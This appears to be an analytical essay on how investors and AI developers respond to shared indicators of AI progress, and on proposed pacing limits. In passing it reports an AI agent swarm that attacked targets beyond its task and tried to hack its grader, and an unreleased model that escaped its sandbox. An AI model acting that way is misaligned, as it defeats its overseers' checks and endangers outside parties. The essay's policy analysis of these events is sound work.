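The broad indices fell by nearly the same amount both times, but different companies bore the losses. Kimi K3 cost about as much as other leading models, so it gave investors no new reason to expect lower spending on chips. Its list price was about half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced about twice as much text as the typical model, so running the whole Intelligence Index on it cost only 29% less than on Sol. Taboga interprets the release as news that one more company could supply a leading model at the usual price. That would hurt Zhipu AI and MiniMax most, since they sell similar models and little else.

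Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of a model release. Companies were publishing their earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Other news may have offset part of the reaction or added to it, so the effect of the releases could have been larger or smaller than the falls. In a headline among Taboga's sources, TechTimes nevertheless credited Kimi K3 with wiping $3.3 trillion from chip stocks.

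Taboga took the date windows from market commentary, which identified them by when prices had moved. A window fixed in advance around DeepSeek's release date would have missed the fall. A window chosen because prices moved in it will always contain a large move, so the table can show who lost most but not whether investors usually react this strongly.

Investors took a week to react to DeepSeek but reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately. One explanation is that more analysts were following Chinese models by then. Another is that investors who remembered the reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 expected everyone else to sell and did not want to be last. The second explanation would fit the laboratory finding that people who had already played a pure matching game initially gave more weight to a shared hint. But the prices are consistent with both explanations, and the publicity test cannot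 distinguish between them because the content and the publicity arrived together.

Ordinary updating explains the pattern of losses well, but it is harder to say whether their size was right, especially for Zhipu AI. Its GLM-5.2 lost its position as the highest-scoring model with downloadable weights. But GLM-5.2 cost less than a third as much as Kimi K3 to run through the index and produced text more than five times as fast, so customers who wanted cheap, fast answers had no obvious reason to leave. A 35.1% fall looks large for a company that kept those advantages.

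Kimi K3's rank also soon became less important. Within days, Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which moved to the top of the index. If investors had priced Zhipu AI mainly on the ranking, its share price should then have partly recovered. Taboga does not follow share prices that far, so whether this happened remains open.

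### Announcements about AI agents

An announcement may move prices even without a benchmark score. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) examines how investors responded to Anthropic's statements about what AI agents can do. One statement was about COBOL, an old programming language that many banks and insurers still depend on. If AI can rewrite COBOL programs cheaply, companies that charge to maintain and replace them may lose business.

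Gong compared eight such service companies, including IBM and Accenture, with sixteen financial companies that may depend on old software and seven large software and infrastructure companies used as a benchmark. Gong measured each share's *abnormal return*, which is its actual return minus the return predicted from its usual relationship with the benchmark. Over the three trading days centred on February 24, 2026, abnormal returns averaged −6.39% for the service companies and −2.61% for the financial companies.

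Almost all of the service companies' fall came before the study's central date, February 24. Their abnormal return over February 24 and 25 was only −0.92%, so about five and a half points of the loss came on February 23, the day the television channel CNBC covered the story. Gong's main source for February 24 is a Reuters report of IBM's steepest daily fall since 2000. The study therefore centres on a date when the press reported a crash, and Gong says that this date also separated the groups of companies most clearly. Centring the study on such a date makes a large effect likely from the start, as with Taboga's windows.

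Publicity may have contributed to the market reaction in February 2026. Anthropic had already held a webinar on modernizing old financial software in August 2025 and another, on using its coding agent in service companies, on January 27, 2026. Service companies' shares fell 2.22% around the second webinar, with no unusual trading. The much larger fall came with the press coverage in February. But Anthropic also released new material on code modernization in 2026, so investors may have been reacting partly to new content.

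The results are harder to interpret because trading in the seven benchmark companies rose almost as much in February as trading in the service companies, so investors were probably reassessing the benchmark companies too. The study shows only how the other groups did relative to them. The losses at banks and insurers are hard to explain, because cheaper software replacement should save them money. These losses could reflect fears about the cost of reorganizing, or just a few bad days for financial shares compared with software shares.

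Gong also tested whether shares fell further at companies that mention old software more often in their official filings, and found no measurable difference. Service companies were associated with a further loss of 2.6 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Even that result is probably less certain than it appears, because the companies' shares all moved on the same few days for partly the same reasons. Gong describes the exercise as exploratory.

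Over the seven trading days around February 24, the service companies' abnormal return was −7.63%, so there was no quick rebound. The simplest explanation is that investors revised their views about which businesses AI threatens, though publicity may also have contributed. A few days is too short to tell whether they overreacted.

### Many releases at once

Studies that average over many model releases come closer to the test described at the beginning, because they do not depend on one dramatic day and researchers can select the release dates without looking at prices.

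*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of leading models and sorts American companies by how exposed their shares had been to AI over the previous 13 weeks. Over the day of a release and the next trading day, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by about 0.7%. After five trading days, the difference was about 1.2%. For 36 releases by less prominent developers, the corresponding differences were about 0.2% and 0.7%.

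On average, the initial reaction grew, whereas overreaction would have led to a reversal. This weakly suggests that investors were complacent and slow to respond, but the extra half a percentage point may be chance. AI shares also rose strongly over these years, so the more exposed group may have pulled ahead even in weeks without a release, and the study's adjustment for the general market may not fully remove this effect.

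The average also hides individual cases. An investor can overreact to one release and underreact to the next, and the two errors would partly cancel. The study's calendar lists R1 under its release date, January 20, so the two shorter windows end before Nvidia's crash.

Bond prices suggest that the reactions last longer than a few days. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 major releases by four developers between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds and on inflation-protected bonds fell around these releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that counted as good news about the pace of AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

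The falls in bond yields are the best evidence here that investors were revising their forecasts in the ordinary way. If they had responded only to publicity, yields should have fallen after the most heavily promoted releases, whether or not those releases changed anyone's forecast. If they had overreacted, as Nvidia's sellers seem to have done, yields should have recovered within days.

Bond yields that stay low for a few weeks could reflect a sound judgement or a shared error that nothing has yet corrected. The crowdsourced forecast is public, so bond investors and forecasters may have read the same headlines and made the same mistake. Prices can also reverse only when better information arrives. Investors learned within weeks that technology companies were still buying chips, but they may have to wait years to learn whether AI will transform the economy. In the market that Allen and colleagues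 modelled, traders who plan to sell early keep the price close to the shared expectation until the asset is about to pay out.

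## Whether one indicator could synchronize AI developers and governments

Developers, governments and investors could misjudge the pace of AI together simply because they all read the same inaccurate figure. For their wish to match one another to enlarge that mistake, as it does in Morris and Shin's model, five premises would have to hold:

1. Decisions to race, slow down or regulate are strategic complements, and the coordination weight, r, is high.
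2. The actors hold independent private evidence about the pace of AI.
3. They all watch the same indicator, and know that the others watch it too.
4. The indicator's error is large.
5. The joint mistake is costly or hard to undo.

The actors have a reason to overweight the indicator only if their actions are complements. They must also have private evidence to neglect, and they must watch the same indicator, because otherwise no single one would help them predict one another. The harm depends on the size of the error and how damaging the mistake is. The argument applies Morris and Shin's model to actors they did not have in mind, and the values of r in the calculations here are illustrative.

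### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

The closest thing to a synchronized decision in AI so far began on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

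Neither reason was a benchmark score, a time horizon or a compute figure. Amodei came closest to citing an indicator in an interview, where he called the exponential rate of development a warning sign, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

Rivals agreed with Amodei within hours. By early afternoon in California, the heads of three leading American AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, joined them the same day.

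For everyone outside Anthropic, the essay was itself an imprecise headline indicator. "Drastically faster" could mean one and a half times the old pace or five times, and Anthropic's central estimate in August had been just below two.

However, the other executives do not seem to have overweighted it, because they had reached similar views before the essay appeared. In late July, staff at several rival companies signed a joint letter. It did not ask any company to slow down yet, but it called on Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI went further in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment in which OpenAI was testing it. That decision rested on OpenAI's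 own evidence and came more than three weeks before Amodei's essay.

Agreeing also required little, and some of those who agreed had their own interests. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Elon Musk's data centres, and quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought the essay made a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. An announcement by a company in that position might be biased in a predictable direction.

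Financial markets could not respond until Monday morning, when Nvidia fell by more than 3%, Intel, AMD and Marvell fell by 5–6%, and an index of chip companies lost almost 6%. But Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split by saying that a slowdown would reduce chipmakers' orders but let the big technology companies stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had.

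The split suggests that investors were working out who would gain or lose, and not just selling whatever the headlines mentioned, but it is weak evidence about the size of the reaction. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel that morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and investors expected another rise in interest rates. These pressures would explain a general fall better than a split, but they make it impossible to say how much of the chipmakers' loss was due to Amodei. AI shares recovered a week later, apparently for other reasons.

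The developers' later actions were more alike on oversight than on speed. Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until after 2026 while it worked on safety. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

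It is much harder to tell whether anyone slowed down. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote of pausing the training and evaluation of their top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". This may have been a continuation of the August pause or a separate one. Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This is consistent with Amodei's essay, which said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But nobody outside the company knows how good the November model would have been without the essay.

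The American government did not act in step with the developers at first. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Within about two months, however, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and had issued an accord on superintelligence. In his second essay, Amodei credits the accord with advocating steps similar to Anthropic's across the industry. Because the government first dismissed the announcement and later adopted part of it, it does not appear to have given public signals too much weight. It could equally have been responding to what Berkowitz describes as a sudden surge of public anger.

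### Whether a rival's pause invites a pause or a sprint

Companies that call for a slowdown usually describe their decisions as complements. Dawn reported that Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. In a post quoted by Futurism, the company wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Amodei told ABC News much the same that month (Good Morning America, 2026). If Anthropic and Amodei are right, the first premise holds for a pause.

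But Anthropic's warning about a new front-runner also implies that somebody would take advantage of the pause. On the Monday after the essay, the technology analyst Dan Ives argued to investors that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Over the same weekend, the Chinese developer Z.AI raised another $5 billion. A rival's pause may make racing more attractive to a company in second place, in which case the company's actions are strategic substitutes for the leader's.

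A headline would have a considerably weaker effect in a race where the leader wants to match its rival but the follower does the opposite. Suppose the leader has r = 3/4, and the follower moves three quarters of a point in the opposite direction for every point by which it expects the leader to depart from the fundamental. The published figure and each company's own tests are equally precise, so the published figure should get a weight of 0.50. In equilibrium the leader gives it 0.60 and the follower 0.27, whereas both would give it 0.80 if both wanted to match. The contrarian follower therefore removes two thirds of the leader's overweighting, because the leader can no longer count on its rival to follow the headline.

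Some developers may also race whatever the others do. If a company expects to do better by racing whether or not its rivals pause, it has no reason to forecast their actions, and it will give the headline indicator only as much weight as the indicator's precision justifies. Berkowitz observed that with so much money at stake, it is hard to imagine companies restraining themselves, especially if they are unsure of their competitors.

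Luria described the choice as all or nothing, with either everybody racing or everybody agreeing to slow down. He doubted that the developers were slowing down, because they had announced no moratorium on training, although OpenAI had announced its own pause in August. If he is right about the choice, Morris and Shin's equations understate the effect a public signal can have. In those equations, actors adjust by degrees and there is only one equilibrium. An all-or-nothing game can have two, as in Angeletos and Pavan's example of a project that pays a bonus if enough people invest. A mediocre indicator could then move the whole industry from racing to pausing, or back, if everyone expected everyone else to act on it.

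The sign of r probably differs between decisions as well. Letting in outside evaluators is a small burden for a company, and Amodei says that when job candidates tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies "become much more interested" in it. Adoption by one company then encourages adoption by others, which makes r positive, though a joint mistake about evaluators would do little damage. Governments that fear losing an industry to laxer countries have a reason to match one another's rules, but they may also leave the cost of testing to others, which would lower r. Amodei argued in September that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. If that is true, governments can act on their own judgement without losing much, and their r is lower than talk of a race suggests.

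A high, positive r is therefore plausible for release dates and for a pause among equal rivals, but doubtful for companies that are behind. Nobody has measured r in any of these cases.

### Private evidence at developers and in governments

Svensson's defence of publication relied on central banks knowing at least as much as their audience. But the audience for public AI indicators includes the leading AI developers, who know far more than those indicators show. In June Anthropic published a little of what it knew. Claude was contributing more than 80% of the code in its codebase, engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and the median respondent in a survey of 130 employees reported about four times as much output with AI as without it, according to Quartz (2026). The three unreleased models on its loss curve were a larger secret, so an outsider who judged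 Anthropic by its best public model in August and September had an outdated view of the company.

Governments have much less private evidence of this kind. Good private evidence does not protect developers from overweighting a headline, though, if they also want to anticipate what poorly informed governments and investors will do. Suppose a developer's own evidence is nine times as precise as a published indicator and a government's is one ninth as precise. With r = 3/4, they would weight the indicator as follows:

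| Actor | Weight it deserves | Weight if each group matches only its own kind | Weight if half the actors are developers, half are governments, and all match the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Governments | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Governments follow the headline almost entirely in every case, but mostly because they have little other information, so their excess weight on it is small. Developers' excess weight is large, and it more than doubles when they have to predict governments as well as one another. If the true pace is 4 and the published figure is 10, a developer that cared only about the truth would on average prepare for 4.6. One that also had to predict other developers would prepare for about 5.8, and one that had to predict governments too would prepare for about 7.8. For example, a company might privately think an alarming chart is wrong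 but still reorganize its release plans around the emergency rules it expects the chart to provoke.

The calculation assumes that developers care as much about matching governments as about matching their rivals, which may be too strong. Still, it suggests that better public information would matter most where private information is poorest. If a government had evidence as good as a developer's, both would return to the weight of 0.31.

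Unlike the anonymous crowd in Morris and Shin's model, AI developers are few and can talk to each other. OpenAI's chief executive recently told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Sharing evidence directly would remove the overweighting of the public indicator, because no developer would have to guess what the others had seen.

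Suppose again that the true pace is 4 and a published figure is 10, and that five developers each have a test as precise as that figure, with r = 3/4. If they keep their results to themselves, they will prepare for a pace of 8.8 on average. If they share them, each developer has six equally precise readings and gives the published one a weight of one sixth, so they prepare for 5 on average. Sharing helps less when the tests have a common source of error. If that source accounts for half the variance of each test's error, sharing lowers the average only from about 8.3 to 6.25.

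Competitors have reasons to withhold evidence or to share only what suits them. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, while Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before dealing with safety. Embedded evaluators might be a partial substitute if the same organization works inside several companies, because they could compare evidence that the companies cannot exchange. But their mistakes would affect every company they work in, which would make the companies' private evidence less independent.

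### One indicator, its error and the cost of a shared mistake

In September 2026 the actors relied on the incident, the essay, a researcher's resignation a few days earlier, and whatever each company had seen internally, rather than on one indicator. OpenAI's loss chart in late November came much closer to being a single shared indicator. METR, a forecasting group and Anthropic had all responded to it publicly by December 4, so each knew that the others had read it. Even then, neither of the two main capability indices showed the sharp break that appeared in the loss.

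Disagreement between indicators protects against a shared mistake only while people consult more than one, which may become harder. Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. If most tests stop being informative, more people will rely on the few that remain. The errors in public indicators are certainly large, as the wide range of estimates for the fall in OpenAI's loss shows, but the argument depends on their size relative to the errors in private evidence, which outsiders cannot see.

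The harm from a joint mistake depends on its direction. If developers slow down because of a false alarm, they delay whatever good AI would have done. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. If he is right, a needless delay of one year might lead to a great many preventable deaths. But developers can resume work once they discover the false alarm, whereas if complacency leads them to build systems they cannot control, they may be unable to undo the mistake.

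Overweighting is harder to detect when doing too little is worse than doing too much. In Morris and Shin's model, an actor loses as much from doing two points too much as from doing two points too little. Suppose instead that each point of doing too little does three times as much harm as each point of doing too much. A rational actor should then prepare for a pace that it believes AI has only a one in four chance of exceeding. It will seem to an observer to overreact, even if it weighs every signal correctly and has no interest in what others do. A developer that slows down more than its best estimate warrants may therefore be acting out of caution rather than overweighting the indicator.

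Actors who all make the same mistake also do more damage than the same number making separate mistakes, which would partly cancel out, as in the earlier example of a group that cares only about its average action.

### A common limit based on pretraining loss

The reliance on one number described so far would be accidental, but OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed making it deliberate. In the post that accompanied the loss chart, Pachocki called for "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example is a successor to the monitors that currently read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The limits would depend on pretraining loss "and other measurements", and developers would set another limit once they had met the conditions for passing the first.

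In Morris and Shin's model, actors use a public signal to guess what others will do. Developers that had signed up to a common limit would already know what the others will do, so the number would play a different role. If coordination benefits the group as well as its members, giving the shared number more weight than its precision deserves can be the right policy, and the proposal is meant to obtain that benefit. It also answers the worry about the front-runner, because no company would have to stop alone.

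Each developer would measure the loss of its own model, so an error in one measurement would not automatically mislead the others, but an error in the shared limit would affect them all. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68–0.70, but does not know what they will be. If the developers set the limit at 0.70 and the dangerous abilities appear at 0.73, every company would pass the danger point while keeping to the agreement. Some that might have stopped earlier on their own evidence could feel entitled to continue. If the abilities appear only at 0.65, all of them would stop too soon.

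The companies' measurements would be hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers Anthropic's loss per token, so a naive comparison would place its models much closer to a fixed limit than they should be. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion. Kaplan welcomed work on shared measures, but a limit based on loss would still have the other drawbacks he listed, chiefly that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning.

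The most detailed outside assessment supports the proposal in spite of its faults. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple version in which developers train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would deal with the problem of comparison. Three other problems worry them more:

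- Developers could game the measure. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would assign zero probability to every token containing it, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, though it might be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but could miss subtler ones.
- Existing base models may already be good enough. Reinforcement learning and other later training might turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems without crossing the limit.
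- Better training methods would accumulate unused. If someone stole them, or if the limit were relaxed or a company broke it, capabilities could jump back towards the old trend.

Unused methods would accumulate under the limit, which would also make the indicator misleading. While the limit held, the published loss would stay flat, and an investor or official who watched only that chart could conclude that AI had stalled. When the limit was lifted, the loss would drop sharply, which could cause more alarm than any new discovery justified. The commenter gw explains OpenAI's curve as catching up, which would be the same pattern without an agreement behind it.

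Larsen and colleagues conclude that even an incomplete limit would buy time, and that companies could amend it later. They would prefer one that also restricted research into better training methods. This seems fair if one agrees with them that AI progress should slow down now, whatever the loss is. The uncertainty about where the danger begins is a much more serious fault for someone who wants to use the loss to decide when to slow down.

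A different shared indicator would measure what developers are doing instead of how capable their models are. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each company publish how it divides its computing power between serving customers, improving capabilities and other work, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it. They concede that companies determined to cheat could defeat basic record-keeping, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even for those companies.

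In the model, such a disclosure is a signal of the other actors' actions, not of the fundamental. If every developer could verify that its rivals had cut their capabilities research, it would have less need to guess their plans from a benchmark or a loss chart. The disclosures would also risk starting an information cascade, since developers would see one another's choices.

Verification matters for both schemes. Anthropic admitted in its June post that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's post names no body to decide whether a company has crossed the limit. If companies do not trust one another's measurements, each will have to guess, and the agreement will provide little of the certainty that was its main advantage.

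### The danger of having no alarm

One indicator could push everyone into the same mistake, but without a shared signal everyone may wait too long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the second risk in the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

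Yudkowsky's explanation was that people do not want to look panicky, so they all try to appear calm while watching how the others react. A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge, which makes it socially safe to leave. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, and Yudkowsky could not remember an alarm that had turned out to mean a real fire. He argued that nothing comparable would signal the approach of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking), so people waiting for general agreement would wait until it was too late.

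People who leave a building when a fire alarm sounds give a public signal far more weight than its accuracy justifies. They are right to do so, because leaving takes a few minutes and staying could kill them. Morris and Shin's main model does not include this benefit, because acting together has no value of its own in the model.

Private evidence alone may not be enough to get AI developers to slow down together. Suppose five developers each have an independent 80% chance of noticing when AI becomes dangerous, and none will slow down unless it expects all the others to. A developer that has noticed the danger can be only 41% sure that the other four have too. Each of those four is in the same position, so the chance that all of them act is lower still. A public alarm that everybody hears could lead all five to slow down, even if it were less reliable than any one developer's own evidence.

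Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). Grace doubted both that shame about looking afraid explains most of the inaction and that a group needs a single alarm before it can respond to a danger. Concern about large risks can build gradually as evidence accumulates and more people talk about it, and there are other ways to get a stuck group to act. On this view, there may be many partial alarms of different strengths, with no sharp line between before and after.

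The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better than they fit the idea of a literal fire alarm. Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June, employees of rival companies published their letter in July, and OpenAI paused training in August, all before Amodei's essay. But the speed of the agreement on September 12 suggests that Yudkowsky was also partly right. Several executives who already had reasons for concern said so publicly within hours of the first to do it, as they might have if they had been waiting for someone else to speak first.

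Their agreement does not show that the group was free to act. Acknowledging a danger is easier than stopping work because of it, particularly for a company that thinks its rivals will continue and take its customers. A limit agreed in advance could help by settling what counts as an alarm before anyone has to be the first to react. But developers that stopped for a false alarm might lose months of work, and would be less likely to stop the next time.
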